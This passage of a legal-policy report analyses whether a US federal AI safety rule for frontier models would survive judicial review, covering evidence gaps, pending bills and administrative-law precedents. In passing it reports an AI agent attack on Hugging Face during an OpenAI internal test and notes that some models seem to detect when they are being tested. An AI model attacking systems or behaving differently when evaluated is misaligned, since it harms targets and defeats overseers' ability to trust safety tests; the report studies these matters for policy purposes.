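Much of the evidence belongs to the companies an agency would regulate. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI then withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property, and for the same reason let METR publish only thirty of more than a hundred quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its editing, but it stands by its conclusions. An agency that relied on secret data would have trouble giving the public a fair chance to comment. It could publish its methods and summary results and let independent experts examine the rest in confidence, but a court might not accept that if the confidential data decided the outcome.

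Companies also release new models faster than researchers can study them. In a post on lessons from the novice trial, METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR suggests running a trial about every six months. Even that might not keep the agency's record current, because a major safety standard can take years to finish. By the time a rule was final, a challenger could say that the agency had studied products nobody used any more. The agency would need to show that the danger persists from one generation of models to the next, or explain why it expects the danger to return.

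Nobody has yet run a comparable trial of whether AI helps trained biologists with lab work, and METR expects such studies to be much harder. Better public evidence may come from Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The companies' money could raise questions about the lab's independence.

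### What a sound record would contain

An agency could not remove all this uncertainty, but it could show a court that it had looked for evidence and dealt fairly with what it found. Its record would need:

- a definition of the catastrophe it wants to prevent, and each step by which AI could cause it;
- original logs from incidents where possible, with the safeguards in force at the time and the limits of any investigation;
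- tests of current models, preferably by independent groups, with the methods, the error rates and any signs that a model recognised the test;
- a comparison with what people can already do without AI;
- the studies that found little or no effect, with an explanation of how large an effect they could have missed;
- forecasts with their full range, the exact questions and the forecasters' past accuracy;
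- evidence that the measures it requires would reduce the danger, and what useful work they would prevent;
- a list of the data it asked for and did not get, and of the assumptions it chose as a matter of policy;
- a plan for repeating the main tests when new models replace the ones it studied.

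## Would a federal AI safety rule survive review?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly gives an agency power to regulate frontier models, so an agency would have to base a safety rule on a law written for another purpose. A court would probably strike down such a rule, however good the evidence, unless the rule required little more than information. If Congress passed a new law to change that, a rule that only required reporting would have a good chance of surviving under most wordings of the law, but a rule that required approval before release would probably survive only if the law clearly authorized that requirement.

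### The law in December 2026

Federal oversight of new frontier models is voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 that set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would go further:

- A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license outside organisations to check them. The department could also suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Two committees have had the bill since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
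- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Its sponsors, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).
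- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

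Democrats will control both chambers from January, and many of them promised to act on AI. But the president can veto a bill, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out.

According to the same article, state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, will probably remain the baseline for companies. A developer that objects to how a state agency applies one of these laws would normally sue in state court under that state's administrative law, because the APA covers only federal agencies. *State Farm* and *Benzene* would not bind the state judge. The developer could still argue in federal court that the state law violates the Constitution.

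As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so states could not fill the gap if a court struck down the federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

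### Why an old statute is a weak base

The main obstacle to basing an AI safety rule on an older law is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for a power of great importance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A Clean Air Act provision from 1970 told EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had normally taken this to mean equipment or methods that a plant could use on site. In 2015 it decided that the best system included producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court ruled against EPA six to three. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the word "system", taken alone, could cover such a plan. But he required "clear congressional authorization", because EPA had found a sweeping new power in a little-used provision and Congress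 had repeatedly declined to adopt a similar programme. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress uses broad words on purpose so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee.

AI is a good example of the kind of problem Kagan had in mind, but her view lost. An agency that used an old statute to control the release of frontier models would be claiming a new power over a huge industry. A challenger could also cite the pending bills as a sign that Congress does not think agencies already have that power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the doctrine and other parts of administrative law will make new legislation necessary.

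The doctrine is less of a problem for a rule that only requires companies to report information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. It would have required companies that developed advanced models or had very large computing clusters to send the department quarterly reports and answer its questions, according to the law firm Steptoe. The department relied mainly on an executive order President Biden had signed in 2023 and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law it already used to survey industries important to national defence.

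That law was a fairly good fit because it authorizes surveys, and the department would have been conducting one. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed, so no court tested the argument. The power to conduct surveys would be a poor basis for blocking a model.

### One rule in three strengths

Suppose Congress passes a law that names frontier models and tells an agency to protect the public from the dangers they create. The agency could write a light rule that requires developers to report their safety tests and any serious incidents. It could go further and require them to run specified tests before releasing a model, or forbid them to release a model without the agency's approval.

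Whether the rule survived would depend partly on what the law requires the agency to find. The table covers three wordings of that requirement that Congress or the courts have already used. No court has reviewed such a rule, so the table is analysis rather than a summary of rulings. It assumes that the agency has compiled a careful record from the evidence available in December 2026 and has answered the main public comments.

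| Analysis: would the rule survive? | "Significant risk" | "Unreasonable risk", with substantial evidence | "May reasonably be anticipated to endanger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report tests and incidents | Probably | Perhaps, but doubtful in the Fifth Circuit | Very probably |
| Run specified tests before release | Could go either way | Probably not | Probably |
| Obtain approval before release | Probably not | Very probably not | Could go either way |

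Under a "significant risk" standard, *Benzene* would require the agency to show that such a risk more likely than not exists. It could probably do so for hacking by AI agents, which has already happened, but not for an AI-assisted pandemic. It would therefore do best to base the rule on hacking and choose tests that measure it. A reporting rule would also be easier to defend, because Stevens let OSHA monitor workers at exposures it could not yet prove dangerous. An approval rule would treat every new model as dangerous until its developer showed otherwise, and *Benzene* rejected a similar assumption about carcinogens.

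"Unreasonable risk" is the hardest statutory standard for the agency to meet. The test from the pool-slide case weighs the severity and likelihood of harm against the burden of the rule, which favors a cheap reporting duty over an approval scheme that could delay a product worth billions. The agency would also need evidence that its measure worked, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission lacked for its warning signs. In the Fifth Circuit, *East Fork* would let a developer argue that the law tolerates some risk and that scientific doubt weakens the agency's finding. Even a reporting rule could lose there if the statute required the agency to find unreasonable risk before issuing any rule.

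The precautionary wording in the last column would let the agency rely on *Ethyl* to treat a small chance of a terrible event as a danger. That should be enough to support a reporting requirement and probably a testing requirement. An approval requirement is less certain to survive even with this wording, because the agency would also have to explain why testing alone would not be enough and what a developer must show to get a model approved. Experts have not agreed on how safe is safe enough. A developer could also challenge each refusal.

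### The developer's brief and the agency's reply

Suppose the agency chooses the testing rule under a precautionary statute, and a large developer sues. Its lawyers could first argue that the rule doesn't fit the evidence. The best-documented incident, the attack on Hugging Face, began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast. A rule about testing before release might not have prevented it, and *State Farm* requires a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice.

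The agency could answer that the attack shows what similar agents might do in customers' hands, but OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have caught the behaviour. The agency would therefore do better to require the tests before a company uses a powerful model internally, as well as before release.

The developer would also call the danger speculative and cite the forever-chemicals case, in which the D.C. Circuit required that a danger be real. The agency would cite *Ethyl* to support acting before harm occurs and *Baltimore Gas* to support deference to scientific predictions. The agency should win this argument on hacking, but its position would be weaker on biological weapons, because the best trial so far found no clear effect from giving novices access to AI.

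The agency also cannot say how likely a catastrophe is. The developer would cite *MetLife* and *Gulf South*, in which regulators lost partly because they had not shown how likely the harm was. The agency could reply that the *MetLife* judge was only enforcing the regulators' own guidance, and that the D.C. Circuit did not make the CFTC "measure the immeasurable". It could also publish a break-even figure. At the usual federal value of $13 million for each death prevented, tests that cost $50 million a year would break even if they cut the annual chance of a disaster that killed 100,000 people by about 1 in 26,000.

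The developer's best argument may be that the agency did not properly consider alternatives, because a judge can follow it without knowing much about AI. NHTSA lost on this ground over airbags, and so did EPA over its first asbestos ban. The obvious alternatives to mandatory tests are reporting alone, the voluntary federal reviews, and developers' own safeguards, which seem to have improved. The agency could respond that OpenAI missed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but under *Chenery* a court could rely on that reason only if the agency gave it when it issued the rule.

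To show the rule's cost, the developer would estimate how each week of delay would affect its sales and research. *Business Roundtable* shows that an agency takes a risk if it ignores such figures. The developer would also argue that delay could make people less safe, because defenders use the same models to find and fix software flaws. The D.C. Circuit's 1999 ruling on the health benefit of ozone is a precedent for this argument.

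The agency could cite *Michigan v. EPA* and the Fifth Circuit's ruling on share buybacks to argue that it need not put every cost in dollars, but it would still have to respond to the developer's numbers. The agency could reduce the problem by letting defenders use a model during testing.

Finally, the developer could attack the tests themselves. Some models seem to detect when they are being tested, so their test results may not predict how they behave in use. EPA lost the aluminium-waste case, *Columbia Falls*, because it relied on a test it knew was inaccurate. The agency could reply that courts accept imperfect scientific models, and that it would publish the tests' error rates and revise the tests as evidence came in. The argument is also awkward for the developer because it implies that the company's own tests may understate the danger.

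Developers would probably also bring free-speech claims, but Mark and Scher think an approval scheme could survive them if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court.

### Can the agency move fast enough?

A rule that would survive judicial review may still come too late. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome because AI advances faster than agencies work. OSHA's slow progress on workplace standards supports their warning.

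Congress could set deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue its first rules and would make it review its requirements for safety plans at least once a year. But the bill keeps the notice-and-comment procedure, and 180 days is very little time to propose a rule, read the comments and answer them. A hurried agency may meet the deadline and still have its rule blocked because it did not adequately answer a single comment, as happened to EPA in *Ohio v. EPA*. *Chlorine Chemistry* suggests that courts would not accept the deadline as an excuse.

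The bill's emergency orders would be much faster. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review that order until the Secretary issued a final one, so the government could restrict a model for several weeks before defending its evidence to a judge. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The orders could not serve as a general testing rule, because each one must concern a present or impending risk from a particular model.

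A court could also strike down the rule over a bad cost-benefit analysis. The SEC has lost several rules this way, and AI developers could easily afford economists to look for mistakes. Some people who considered this risk before *Loper Bright* thought such losses would be rare, because judges seldom examine these analyses closely and, when they do, usually require only a sensible reason for each choice. *Loper Bright* did not directly change this, but the prediction seems too optimistic for a costly rule. The White House, which reviews major rules first, may be a greater obstacle than the courts.

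### What Congress could write

Congress could help most by deciding for itself which models to regulate. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and could not deploy the model without doing so. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would not have to find that the model was dangerous, so a challenger would have no finding of risk to attack. Congress took a similar approach to infant products, and the resulting rule on sleep products survived in court.

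But the bill does not say that a model must pass the tests. If the department blocked a model that had done badly, the developer could argue that Congress had authorised only testing, and the major questions doctrine would support that argument. Congress would need to explicitly empower the department to block models that do badly.

If Congress lets an agency judge the danger, the definition of the harm will matter a great deal. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must come from certain causes, such as help with weapons or an attack without meaningful human oversight. An agency could support a finding about harm on that scale much more easily than one about tens of thousands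 of deaths. But the smaller harm would make it harder to show that the rule breaks even. If the tests cost $50 million a year and the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the tests would have to cut the annual probability of the disaster by 5 percentage points.

The bill also includes a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The department would have to apply this test when licensing the outside organisations that check developers. A challenger could then object again that probabilities were missing, an objection that precautionary wording would largely avoid.

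Anthropic has drafted a bill with similar thresholds but a different decision-maker. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The judge would presumably decide whether the danger was real, instead of reviewing the department's reasoning. The government would then lose most of the deference it gets when it defends its own decision.

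Several less prominent choices could also decide a case:

- Congress could send every challenge to the D.C. Circuit. The FRONTIER Act sends challenges to emergency orders to the federal courts in Washington, but its rulemaking section has no such clause. A developer could presumably challenge an ordinary rule in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's precedents apply.
- It could choose arbitrary-and-capricious review over substantial evidence, which the Fifth Circuit treats as stricter.
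- It could say that a risk counts if the agency "determines" that it does, since *Loper Bright* lets Congress leave such judgments to an agency. The FRONTIER Act does this for the computing-power threshold, but allows the department only to raise it. The department could not lower the threshold to cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.
- It could cover models that a company uses only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would reach an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers do cover internal use.
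- It could give the agency a right to evidence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the department would not have to rely on what a company chose to share.

An approval rule's chance of surviving review would depend most on who had the burden of proof. If Congress made AI developers prove that a model was safe enough, the agency could refuse approval when their evidence was weak, as FDA did with flavoured vapes, without proving that the model was dangerous. The rule would then probably survive, but it would keep some safe and useful models off the market because nobody could yet prove them safe.
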